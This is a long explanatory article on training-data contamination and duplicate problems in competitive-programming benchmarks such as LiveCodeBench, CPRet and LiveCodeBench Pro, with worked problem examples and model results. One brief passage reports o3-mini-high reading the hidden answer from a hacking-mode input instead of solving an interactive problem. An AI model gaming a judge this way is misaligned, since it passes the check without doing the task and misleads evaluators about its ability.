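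But a gradual improvement among contestants should produce a gradual decline in GPT-4's success rate. Instead, the rate fluctuated only a little across more than ten years of problems and then fell sharply around the model's training cutoff. In a later version of their study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts and colleagues also compared the mix of difficulty ratings and topics before and after the cutoff and found no significant change. This rules out a large shift towards harder categories, but it cannot show that a given rating represented the same difficulty throughout.

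GPT-4-turbo provides a better test because its training cutoff was April 2023, so its training data could include problems that were new to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues compared the two models on the easiest band of problems. GPT-4-turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4 on problems from before September 2021 and better on those published between the two cutoffs. Both did badly on problems from after April 2023. If GPT-4 had declined only because problems became harder in September 2021, GPT-4-turbo should have declined at the same point. But GPT-4-turbo remained slightly ahead on the newest problems, so a small part of its advantage may have come from greater ability.

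Longer or more confusing stories could also have made newer problems harder for a language model without making them harder for people. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 simplify the statements of new problems in the easiest band, removing the stories, before solving them. Its success rate did not improve, going from 11.54% to 11.14%.

Problems can still become harder suddenly. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tracked the ratings of three newer models over recent contests. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds, ending at around 1400. One explanation in the study is that setters had begun to choose problems that models handle badly, to make cheating less useful. A drop of 600 points therefore does not by itself prove contamination. But this explanation does not work for the problems of late 2021, when no public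 model could solve enough contest problems for setters to need to guard against it.

On this evidence, familiarity is the best explanation for most of GPT-4's drop, though how much of the 600 points it accounts for is uncertain.

### LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to let researchers repeat this comparison for any model. They collect problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests and label each one with its contest date. Users can then see how each model performs on problems from a chosen period. To compare models fairly, they keep only problems from after the models' latest training cutoff. If a developer has not published a cutoff, they use the model's release date instead.

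The version in the 2025 paper had 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024. Jain and colleagues left out problems probably too hard for any model of the time and relied mainly on LeetCode and AtCoder. They also removed problems with more than one correct output, since a simple comparison with the expected answer would reject some correct programs. Each problem has more than 18 tests on average. When a site did not publish its tests, they had GPT-4-turbo write programs to generate inputs. They used ten attempts per problem to estimate pass@1.

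Several models' scores dropped sharply on newer problems. A version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, when the model was released. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems published after its training cutoff in late 2023. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

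Smaller changes are harder to interpret. A two-month window contains about 40 LeetCode problems. If a model solves around half of them, two windows can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. DeepSeek's drop is much larger than that, but many month-to-month changes are not.

Scores dropped mainly on LeetCode problems and stayed fairly stable on AtCoder. DeepSeek's model did far worse on new LeetCode problems, so at least some of them must have been unfamiliar rather than old interview questions. The stable AtCoder scores could mean that the models had seen few AtCoder solutions, or that old and new AtCoder problems use equally familiar methods.

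Later contests might also have been harder, so Zhang and Stadie compared each model's drop with that of models whose cutoffs were later than every problem. Any drop in those models' scores should reflect changes in the problems. On about 200 problems from each side of its October 2023 cutoff, GPT-4o's drop was 9.0 percentage points larger than that of the comparison models. This estimate barely changed when they accounted for difficulty labels, and it disappeared when they used other models' cutoff dates instead of GPT-4o's own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's extra drop was 9.5 points, but it was no longer clearly different from zero after they accounted for difficulty.

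A model can also be familiar with old problems without performing worse on those published after its training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a drop after their cutoffs on the original problems, but showed no clear drop on the reworded ones. Their advantage on older problems therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the wording. Because rewording can hide contamination, the absence of a drop does not prove that the training data was clean.

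### Models of 2025 and 2026

The drops seem to have become smaller in newer models. Zhang and Stadie repeated their LiveCodeBench analysis on four models released in 2025, with a single attempt per problem. The extra drop at each model's own 2024 cutoff was 0.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and −0.2 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The confidence intervals reach about 7 points in either direction, so they rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's but not one of a few points. DeepSeek-V3 had an extra drop of 5.1 points, but the largest changes came at dates in April and May 2024 rather than at its July cutoff. The result for GPT-5 was −11.9 points. Contamination would produce a positive number, so Zhang and Stadie concluded that the comparison models were not a suitable baseline for GPT-5.

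Research on fixing software bugs shows a similar trend. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how much contamination affected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. The estimated effect fell from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025, and was smaller for higher-scoring models.

A smaller drop may not mean that a model remembers less. Suppose again that familiarity is worth 600 rating points, which multiplies the odds of success by about 32. A model that solves 12% of new problems would then solve 81% of familiar ones, a difference of 69 percentage points. A model that solves 95% of new problems would solve 99.8% of familiar ones, a difference of only 5 percentage points. As models come close to solving every problem, the before-and-after comparison detects familiarity less well, but familiarity also distorts their scores less.

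Where problems are still hard enough, models' scores still differ between older and newer ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared models on mathematics competitions from before and after their cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% higher on the older ones, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also did better on older competitions, but by less than half as much. Only a fifth of the problems were newer than Gemini's cutoff, and the older competitions may have been easier, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

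LiveCodeBench cannot settle the question for the models of 2026. GPT-5.5, for example, has a training cutoff of December 2025, and every LiveCodeBench problem is older than that, so there are no later problems for comparison.

Old results are also a poor guide to performance on new problems. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used 28 models' LiveCodeBench scores to predict their scores in later months. With related versions of the same model grouped, predictions one month ahead were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and predictions a year ahead by 18.7 points. Familiarity with the older problems could cause these errors, but so could changes in the contests.

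## Repeated problems and searchable archives

A problem published after a model's training cutoff has a new statement, but its solution may be years old. Setters usually present a mathematical question through a story, and the same question fits many stories. One Codeforces problem is to count the pairs of positions i < j in a permutation p of up to 500,000 numbers for which p(i) × p(j) is divisible by i × j. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found almost the same question in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. In that version, the numbers belonged to a chef, and the list was shorter and could contain repeats.

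Problems like these are duplicates. A solver who knows one already has most of the solution to the other, regardless of when that one was published.

### Exact, near and method matches

Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPRet*, distinguish three degrees of duplication:

- In an exact match, a program accepted for one problem passes the other unchanged.
- In a near match, the program needs only small edits, which someone who does not know the other problem could reasonably make.
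- In a method match, the idea and the approach are the same, but the code differs in its details.

The Codeforces problem "Legs" asks for the smallest number of chickens and cows that could have n legs between them. CodeChef, another contest site, already had the same problem, with the same input limits, under the name FARMLEGS. In *I accidentally copied a CodeChef problem*, the setter, cry, explained that the idea came from school word problems and that the matching limits were a coincidence. The limits were originally higher, but after a tester's slow program passed all the tests, cry lowered them rather than add another test, which would have lengthened the judge's queue.

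Deng and colleagues cite "Passable Paths" on Codeforces and KPATHQRY on CodeChef as a near match. In both, the program is given a tree, which is a network without cycles, and must decide whether a single path can pass through all the points in a given set. The CodeChef version puts several trees in one input, so its program needs one more loop.

Codeforces problems 1175D and 1903C, which a contestant compared in *why the quthor of today's div2-912 round use the same idea*, are an example of a method match. In both, the solver must cut a list of numbers into consecutive blocks to get the largest possible total, where numbers in the first block count once, those in the second count twice, and so on. The older problem, 1175D, fixes the number of blocks, while 1903C leaves it open.

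Both problems can be solved by noticing that starting a new block at some position adds one more copy of everything from there to the end. In the list 5, −2, 4, a cut before the −2 adds 2 to the total, and a cut before the 4 adds 4. If any number of blocks is allowed, making both cuts gives the best total, 7 + 2 + 4 = 13. If there must be exactly two blocks, the better cut gives 7 + 4 = 11. A program for the first case adds every positive gain, while a program for the second sorts the gains and adds the largest, one for each required cut.

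The boundaries between these levels are partly a matter of judgement, and a program that solves one problem may solve another without the reverse being true. In *What are some examples of surprisingly similar problems across different contests*, users paired two problems that ask for the smallest number whose digits are all different and add up to a given total. The first allows totals up to 45 and the second up to 50. Different digits cannot add up to more than 45, so a program for the second problem has to detect impossible totals. That program also solves the first problem, but a program written for the first may fail on the second.

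### How repeats happen

Even people who know both problems can fail to notice that they match. In *A notorious coincidence (1854E)*, the contestant tfg (2023) described solving a hard Division 1 problem largely from memory. The problem gave a number K and asked for at most 60 positive integers with exactly K subsets adding up to 60. tfg recalled a problem from almost two years earlier that asked for integers with exactly K subsets adding up to 0, and half remembered that the solution mixed a few very small numbers with some large ones. tfg tried a guess along those lines, and it passed.

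Afterwards tfg wrote one program that solved both problems. For the older one, it finds positive integers with K − 1 subsets that sum to 60, then appends −60. Each of those subsets sums to 0 once −60 is included, and the empty set is the Kth subset that sums to 0. The author of the older problem had tested the new round without noticing the resemblance or managing to solve the new problem.

Some repeats look deliberate. The user jeroenodb found that a Codeforces problem had the same sample input, and the same explanation of it, as an older problem on another site.

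In 2023, problem 1793F turned out to be nearly the same as 765F, from a round about five years earlier, and many contestants wanted the newer round not to count towards ratings. Mirzayanov refused, arguing that no coordinator could remember the 8,500 problems in the site's archive and 10,000 more from elsewhere. People who set problems on a narrow range of topics will sometimes have the same idea. Mirzayanov also thought that remembering many problems and knowing how to apply them was "not a bad skill". Contestants objected that users had posted the older problem's number in the comments during the round. Anyone who read the comments could then study the old editorial without copying any code.

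Deng and colleagues measured how often users report duplicate problems by collecting about 130,000 blog posts from Codeforces and 236,000 discussion comments from Luogu, a Chinese programming site. They used keyword filters and a language model to pick out about 5,000 candidates. Experienced competitors then checked these by hand and confirmed about 700 pairs of duplicates. The number of discussions about duplicates grew from 3 in the earliest year to 285 in the latest, though this may partly reflect a larger archive and more people writing about it. The figures also include only the repeats that somebody noticed.

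### Searching an archive by meaning

In a 2021 post called *Problem Database*, Um_nik, a contestant and CodeChef administrator, asked for help identifying repeated problems. Setters had to rely on Google and their own memories to find out whether a problem was new, and the stories in problem statements made searching difficult. Um_nik offered about $1,000 for a database that setters could search by a problem's underlying meaning.

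Many replies were sceptical. One user thought a machine that could interpret a problem's meaning would almost be able to solve it. Several suggested comparing solutions instead, since problems with similar solutions are usually similar. A teacher of machine learning proposed training a model to place a short problem statement close to the programs that solve it.

In November 2023, TLE (2023) announced a working search engine in *Finally, semantic search for competitive programming problems*. It covered Codeforces and a defunct Chinese site, and by July 2024 it held 160,000 problems. Su, Nie and Meng (2025), in *OI-Assistant*, surveyed six large contest sites, including Codeforces, LeetCode and Luogu, and found that none offered a search for problems with the same underlying mathematics.

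Su and colleagues built such a search for about 11,000 Luogu problems. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model removes the story and keeps the mathematical question. The problem about the shop's takings might become "given a list of numbers, find the sum between two positions, many times". A problem about a farmer's milk yields could reduce to the same sentence.
2. An embedding model turns the simplified text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together.
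3. The system has already done the same for every problem in the archive and stored the vectors in an index.
4. It compares the new vector with the stored ones and returns the closest problems.
5. A language model reads the best candidates and puts them in order.

TLE's search also simplifies the statement before embedding it, according to SourcePulse's *is-my-problem-new*, a summary of its code.

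A common way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it gives 0. The maximum is 1, when the vectors point in the same direction. A problem's similarity score is its highest value against any earlier problem.

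CPRet includes an embedding model that Deng and colleagues trained specifically for contest problems. They started by teaching it to place each problem near the programs that solve it, much as the teacher had suggested in 2021, using about 39,000 problems and 2.9 million programs. They then trained it on sets of three problems: a problem x, a duplicate of it and a decoy that looks similar but is not a duplicate. The training reduces this loss:

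loss = max(0, similarity(x, decoy) − similarity(x, duplicate) + α)

The loss reaches zero only when the duplicate's similarity score exceeds the decoy's by at least the margin α. With a margin of 0.2, for example, scores of 0.7 for the duplicate and 0.6 for the decoy give a loss of 0.1.

Deng and colleagues tested how well the model could find the 202 known duplicates of 168 problems in a collection of about 10,900. Their measure gives full marks if a problem's only duplicate comes first in the results, half marks if it comes third and nothing if it is outside the top ten. The model scored 60 out of 100, compared with 45 for the general code model they started from, and a larger version scored 74. A search that returns no match is therefore only weak evidence that a problem is new.

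The search can still be useful to organisers. Deng and colleagues opened it to the public in May 2025, and it handled nearly 2,000 queries in the first week. They tried it on the 12 problems of a 2025 Chinese university contest. For six of them, one of the top three results was a real match. Four of these problems were almost identical to older ones, and the other two had the same approach as older ones.

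A tool that setters use to check whether a problem is new can also lead a contestant to its solution. Someone replying to Um_nik had warned that a public version would have serious implications for competitive programming. When TLE's search appeared, users suggested blocking it during contests, and one said it could have given away a problem in that day's round. Another thought it might reduce cheating, because setters could catch repeats before contestants did. Setters also risk leaking a secret problem if they enter it on a public website, so Deng and colleagues released their models for people to run on their own computers.

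### Similarity and models' scores

Deng and colleagues compared their similarity scores for 388 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 September 2024 with the models' average pass rates on those problems. Pass rates rose steadily from the least similar group of problems to the most similar. The trend was strongest for medium problems and slight for hard ones. It reversed slightly for easy ones, which the researchers attribute to a few outliers. Models already solved most of the easy problems, so similarity had little room to help.

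Problems that resembled older ones were also less useful for distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini each have low, medium and high settings, which control how much computation they use on a problem. On the least similar problems, the high settings did much better than the low ones. The gap narrowed as similarity increased and nearly vanished for similarity scores between 0.8 and 0.9. Deng and colleagues suggest that models on weaker settings could rely on memorised patterns when a problem resembled an older one.

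The gap would also shrink if the similar problems were easier, because every setting would then pass nearly all of them. Familiarity could cause this ceiling effect, but so could anything else that makes problems easier.

Deng and colleagues checked whether the similar problems were easier by comparing average similarity scores across LiveCodeBench's difficulty labels. The averages differed only slightly, at 0.652 for easy problems, 0.634 for medium and 0.625 for hard. But the easy problems' scores were also more spread out, so if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 5.6% of easy problems score above 0.8, compared with 1.0% of hard ones. Those above 0.8 would make up only a dozen or so of the 388 problems, and easy ones would be heavily over-represented among them.

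With only three difficulty labels, problems that share a label can also vary a lot in difficulty. Problems with high similarity scores may mostly be of standard types, such as finding a shortest route. Any archive has many similar problems, and these standard types may be easier than other problems with the same label. A model could do well on them because it has learned a common method thoroughly, without having seen a duplicate of the problem it is solving.

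### What a matched experiment would need

To separate these explanations, researchers would need pairs of new problems matched in topic, length, source and difficulty, where only one of each pair has an older duplicate. The difficulty ratings would have to come from people who had not seen the duplicate, because anyone who had would also find the new problem easier. The researchers would also need to know what was in the model's training data, because the model may not have seen every problem in CPRet's archive.

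Researchers could learn more by controlling the exposure. They would train three copies of a model identically, except that one would also see the duplicate and another would also see a different problem of the same standard type. If only the copy that saw the duplicate improved over the third copy, familiarity with that problem would be the cause. If both improved equally, practice with the type would be enough to explain the gain.

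Spiesberger and colleagues came closest to this, although they did not run the training experiment on contest problems. They first searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of 468 Codeforces problems. A language model judged the 100 closest candidates for each problem from each part of the data and found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems. Easier problems were more likely to have one. Developers normally remove test questions with filters that detect shared wording, but all of these filters together caught only 11% of the duplicate pairs.

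The 75.9% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, and the judge missed some real duplicates. It could be too high because the judge checked 100 candidates for each problem. If it wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, about 63% of problems would gain at least one false duplicate. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed some of these errors. If we count only the closest candidate for each problem, 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate.

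Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Without extra training, the model solved 46.4% of the exercises.

| Extra training | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Reworded duplicates with different code | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8% |

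Each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains from reworded duplicates are uncertain. The gains were much clearer on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, where reworded duplicates raised accuracy from 66% to at least 85% on both halves. Similar texts that were not duplicates made little difference there. On a set of logic puzzles, reworded duplicates barely helped.

The extra training raised scores on MuSR by just as much for mysteries that had no duplicate in the added training data. The model had apparently learned how to solve that kind of mystery, not the answers to particular ones. If the same is true of contest problems, practice with standard types could explain much of CPRet's pattern. But contest problems vary far more than the mysteries, which a single program generated from similar templates.

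Deng and colleagues also tested directly how much similar problems help. They gave three of Alibaba's Qwen models the most similar older problems, each with a solution, and asked them to solve LiveCodeBench problems. Pass@1 rose from 35.8% to 40.8% for the weakest model, from 51.3% to 55.0% for the next, and from 76.8% to 78.0% for the strongest. Similar problems helped, but by much less than the 600 rating points that GPT-4 seemed to gain on problems from before its cutoff. Most of the retrieved problems were probably not duplicates, so this is closer to a test of similarity than of repetition.

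### Recognising a shared method

An older problem that calls for the same method is more useful to a solver who notices the connection. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) tests whether models notice such connections, using 402 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a problem and four others, and the model has to pick the one that calls for the same method. The right answer has the same detailed labels from human experts as the original problem, but very different wording. The three wrong answers are worded like the original but share none of its labels.

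In one question, the original problem is about friends who live along a number line and can each move by at most one step. The task is to find the smallest and largest number of houses they could occupy. The right answer is a problem about cats competing to make the most beautiful ribbon, which also needs a greedy method, one that makes the best available choice at each step. A wrong answer also involves friends along a straight road, but the task is to find how quickly they can all meet, which requires binary search.

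Twelve models averaged 45.1% when they compared the problem statements, where guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest at 65.9%, and GPT-4o scored 41.5%. Li and Mooney revised the study in June 2026, but the models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The models did no worse on questions about problems with higher Codeforces ratings, so recognising which method a problem needs seems to be a largely separate skill from carrying it out.

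Embedding models did worse than guessing when they compared statements, and the best scored 21.6%. A high similarity score can therefore reflect a shared story instead of a shared method, which is another reason to treat CPRet's scores as approximate. However, the questions are designed to mislead the models, so the results do not show how they perform on ordinary problems.

The language models did better when they first tried to solve all five problems and then compared their attempts. Their average accuracy rose to 54.8% with solutions described in English and to 53.4% with programs. With correct solutions written by people, it was 59.7%. Attempts helped even when most were wrong. Qwen3-8B's programs solved only 17.9% of the problems, but comparing them raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 57.0%. A solver who can't finish a problem alone can therefore still get far enough to find a relevant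 older one.

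## Knowledge, derivation and insight: three kinds of difficulty

Two problems with the same rating can be hard for different reasons. One may need a technique that few contestants have learned, and another a trick that is in no textbook. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, whose team included olympiad medallists, sorts contest problems by what would make them easy:

- A knowledge-heavy problem becomes much easier for a contestant who already knows the right technique or has a prepared piece of code.
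- A logic-heavy problem becomes easier for someone who can carry out a long derivation without a slip.
- An observation-heavy problem needs only a few lines of code once the contestant notices one short fact about it.

Many problems are a mixture, so the annotators gave each one a primary and a secondary label.

### Three worked examples

Substring 2, from an AtCoder beginners' contest, is knowledge-heavy. Given two strings of 0s and 1s, S and T, each up to a million digits long, the task is to find the fewest digits to change so that T appears somewhere in S. If S is 01100 and T is 101, T fits over S in three positions, with 2, 2 and 1 mismatched digits, so the answer is 1. For long strings, comparing digit by digit in every position could take 250 billion steps.

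The number of disagreements in one position is

(1s in that stretch of S) + (1s in T) − 2 × (places where both have a 1)

The first term comes from running totals, as in the problem about the shop's takings, and the second never changes. The third is a convolution, a sum of products recalculated as one list slides along another. Multiplying polynomials produces the same sums. Here S becomes x + x², and T written backwards becomes 1 + x². Their product is x + x² + x³ + x⁴, and the coefficients of x², x³ and x⁴ give the third count for the three positions, which is 1 each time. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, can multiply polynomials with a million terms within the three-second limit. A contestant who knows it can paste in a prepared copy, but hardly anyone could invent it during a contest.

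Group Projects, a Codeforces problem, is logic-heavy. The input is a list of up to 200 numbers and a limit t of at most 1000. The program must count the ways to divide the numbers into groups so that the total imbalance is at most t, where a group's imbalance is its largest number minus its smallest. The numbers 1, 3 and 4 can form groups in five ways, with total imbalances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so for t = 2 the answer is 3. For 200 numbers there are more than 10^270 ways, too many to list.

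The solution uses dynamic programming and takes the numbers in increasing order. It tracks only how many groups are "open", meaning that they still need a larger member, and how much imbalance has built up. It stores the number of ways to reach each combination of these two values. If j groups are open, the next number can form a group alone, open a new group, or join one of the j groups and either leave it open or close it.

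The obvious way to track imbalance is to subtract a group's smallest number when it opens and add its largest when it closes, but the running total can then range from about −100,000 to 100,000, which makes about 8 billion combinations. The contestant has to see that a group's imbalance is also the sum of the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list, from its smallest member to its largest. Moving to the next number therefore adds j times the gap to the total. In the example, a group that opens at 1 has an imbalance of 2 when the program reaches 3. If it is still open at 4, its imbalance is 3, and the program can drop it. The total never falls, so the program can discard any total above t, which leaves about 40 million combinations. Each step is fairly natural, but the contestant has to get all of them right.

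Colouring Game, also from Codeforces, is observation-heavy. Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighbouring cells white in a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells. Alice moves first and must include at least one red cell in each move, while Bob must include at least one blue cell. A player who cannot move loses. Alice wins if there are more red cells at the start, and Bob wins if there are more blue. If the numbers are equal, both players want to paint a red and a blue cell together, because that removes one of the opponent's cells, and the first player with no such pair left loses. The result in this case therefore depends only on the stretches of alternating colours.

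Taking a pair from a stretch of n alternating cells leaves two stretches whose lengths add up to n − 2. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, a standard result about games, gives each length a value:

G(n) = mex of G(i) XOR G(n − 2 − i), for i from 0 to n − 2

Here mex is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from a set, and XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. G(0) and G(1) are 0, and the next values are 1, 1, 2, 0, 3, 1. A value of 0 means that the player to move loses. With five alternating cells, for example, any first move leaves room to take exactly one more pair, and the opponent takes it. If there are several stretches, the player to move loses when the XOR of their values is 0 and wins otherwise.

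Calculating all the values up to 500,000 this way would take tens of billions of steps, and the time limit is one second. The key is to notice that the values eventually repeat every 34 lengths. A program can then calculate the first hundred or so and look up the rest, and the solution fits in twenty lines.

These labels depend on the solver as well as the problem. The formula for G(n) describes an older game called Dawson's Kayles, and mathematicians found its cycle of 34 in the 1950s. For a contestant who has read about Dawson's Kayles, Colouring Game is largely a test of knowledge. A contestant can also find the cycle without insight, by printing the first few hundred values and looking at them.

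### How the models of 2025 scored

*LiveCodeBench Pro* contains 584 problems from Codeforces, university contests and olympiads, all from before 25 April 2025. The researchers saved each problem while its contest was running, before solutions appeared online. Experts labelled the problems by hand, because anyone with an accepted solution can edit the topic labels on Codeforces, and some users mislabel problems on purpose. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. Each model had one attempt per problem, in C++, and could not run code or search the web.

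| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

A rating of 2116 put o4-mini-high in the top 1.5% of Codeforces contestants. The scores probably come from only 71 easy and 71 medium problems, because every percentage in those columns matches a whole number of problems out of 71. If so, o4-mini-high solved 38 medium problems, and the margin of error on that score is about 12 percentage points either way.

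The researchers also gave each model a separate rating for each topic, because raw pass rates don't account for how hard the problems are. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that need "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a changing list. But the segment-tree problems had an average rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointers problems. After adjusting for this difference, o4-mini-high's rating was 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

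The model o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, which starts at a Codeforces rating of 2400, only on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming. All three topics are knowledge-heavy or logic-heavy. Most models fell below 1500 on observation-heavy topics such as game theory and greedy methods. Every model except o4-mini-high also fell below 1500 on problems that require careful handling of many separate cases.

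Even o4-mini-high's rating dropped to about 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program queries the judge and must work out something hidden from the replies. On one of these, the related model o3-mini-high wrote a program to read the hidden answer from the input instead of trying to solve the problem. Many interactive problems have a special mode for hacking in which the input includes that answer.

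Experts examined 125 rejected submissions from o3-mini and 125 from people with similar ratings to find out why they failed. The model's submissions had 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation logic. They also included 45 more programs that failed the example in the problem statement, which is less surprising because people could test their code on the example and o3-mini could not. Since both sets contain 125 failures, the comparison shows what share of failures each kind of mistake caused, but not how often o3-mini made a coding mistake per problem attempted.

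### Do the strengths come from training?

*LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes the good results on knowledge-heavy problems to training data in which the necessary patterns "appear verbatim". This is plausible, since thousands of public programs contain a segment tree. But the researchers did not search any training data, and other explanations fit the same results.

The topic ratings may exaggerate the contrast, because they assume that a model's success falls with difficulty as steeply as a person's does. If the problems were spread evenly across each difficulty band, a person rated 2116 would solve about 94% of the easy ones and 19% of the medium ones. If all the medium problems were rated below 2500, that person would solve 34% of them. o4-mini-high solved 83% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, so its success probably fell more slowly. A solver like that gets a higher rating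 on any topic whose problems are mostly hard. The three topics on which o4-mini-high reached grandmaster level are also the three with the highest average difficulty.

This probably does not explain the whole pattern. Interactive problems had a fairly high average rating of 2152, yet o4-mini-high did badly on them. The model's own rating was also no higher in Division 1 rounds (2040) than in the much easier Division 3 rounds (2091).

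Models also write code faster than people do. A problem that needs 200 lines of standard code can have a high rating because few contestants finish typing and debugging it in time. A model writes those lines in seconds, so it would have an advantage on such problems even if it had memorised no more techniques than a strong contestant.

Exposure to the patterns was not enough by itself. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the same base, so their training data contained largely the same code, but it trained R1 to reason at length before answering. R1's rating was about 700 points higher than V3's on segment trees and nearly 1400 points higher on combinatorics. R1's improvement on game theory was among its smallest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse on that topic with reasoning switched on.

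With ten attempts per problem instead of one, o4-mini at its medium setting raised its rating from 1793 to 2334. Game theory, greedy methods and case work were among the five topics where it improved most. A solver can often guess the key fact in such problems without proving it, and extra attempts allow more guesses.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) used language models to turn LiveCodeBench problems that newer models could already solve into harder ones, then tested the newer models on them. On the hard set, GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.8% on the originals to 49.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. The researchers kept only new versions that passed a difficulty filter, so the scores would have fallen even for a solver who had never seen the originals. Reliance on familiar patterns would also cause a drop like this.

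The models must have learned the fast Fourier transform from their training data, as people learn it from books and practice. The evidence does not show that the models succeeded by copying solutions to particular problems.

### What became of the hard problems

Later models quickly beat the 2025 scores. A 2026 leaderboard for *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the Codeforces formula, a solver rated 2887 has about a 14% chance of solving a problem rated 3200, so it should solve some of the hard problems.

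Few sources report results for the hard problems separately. Wizwand's *competitive programming on livecodebench pro 25q1* lists scores on problems from the first months of 2025. The top entry, from March 2026 and apparently for GPT-5.2, has 96.6% on easy problems, 75% on medium ones and 5.9% on hard ones. These percentages correspond to 86 of 89, 45 of 60 and 1 of 17, which add up to the 166 problems that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports for the same set. The one hard problem solved is a small advance on the original study, in which every model scored zero on the hard tier.

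Models have improved a lot since March. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra still had perfect scores on the Vals AI olympiad leaderboard. Olympiad tasks have no official Codeforces ratings, so these results cannot be converted into a score on the hard tier, but they make it very unlikely that the best models would still fail nearly all hard-tier problems.

A new score on the old hard problems would also be less informative than the 2025 score of zero. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the newest part of LiveCodeBench Pro with complete hidden tests covers April to June 2025, so its problems, like those in LiveCodeBench, are older than GPT-5.5's training cutoff.

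Models have also improved on at least one of the observation-heavy topics. In *InteractBench* (2026), a set of only interactive problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 30.5% with a single attempt and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 55.4%. On the hardest group, the rate rose from 9.2% to 36.7%, so the weakness on interactive problems in 2025 was not a fixed limit of language models.

### Having the idea and writing the code

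A rejected program doesn't show whether the solver lacked the idea or implemented it badly. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models the idea. They collected 83 problems from regional university contests and from exams at the National University of Singapore, choosing contests that the big online sites do not host. Each model attempted every problem in three ways: directly, after writing its own editorial, and after reading an editorial by the problem's setter or tester. If a model fails a problem directly but solves it with the expert's editorial, it was probably missing the idea.

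The 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1.

| Model | Directly | With its own editorial | With an expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
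| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

With the expert's editorial, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about half as often. The average model failed only about a fifth less often, so weaker models often could not use the idea even when they were given it. On the hardest third of the problems, GPT-5 solved 11 of 29 without the editorial and 18 with it.

Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation, but some may have other causes. Editorials are written for experienced contestants and often leave out steps, so a reader may still have to solve part of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own editorials than with the experts', which would be odd if the experts' editorials always supplied everything except the code. However, each model had only one attempt in each condition, so small differences are unreliable.

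Misreading the problem was rarely the cause of failure. An olympiad medallist checked 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found only one that got a crucial detail of the task wrong. In it, DeepSeek-R1 invented a condition that ruled out valid solutions.

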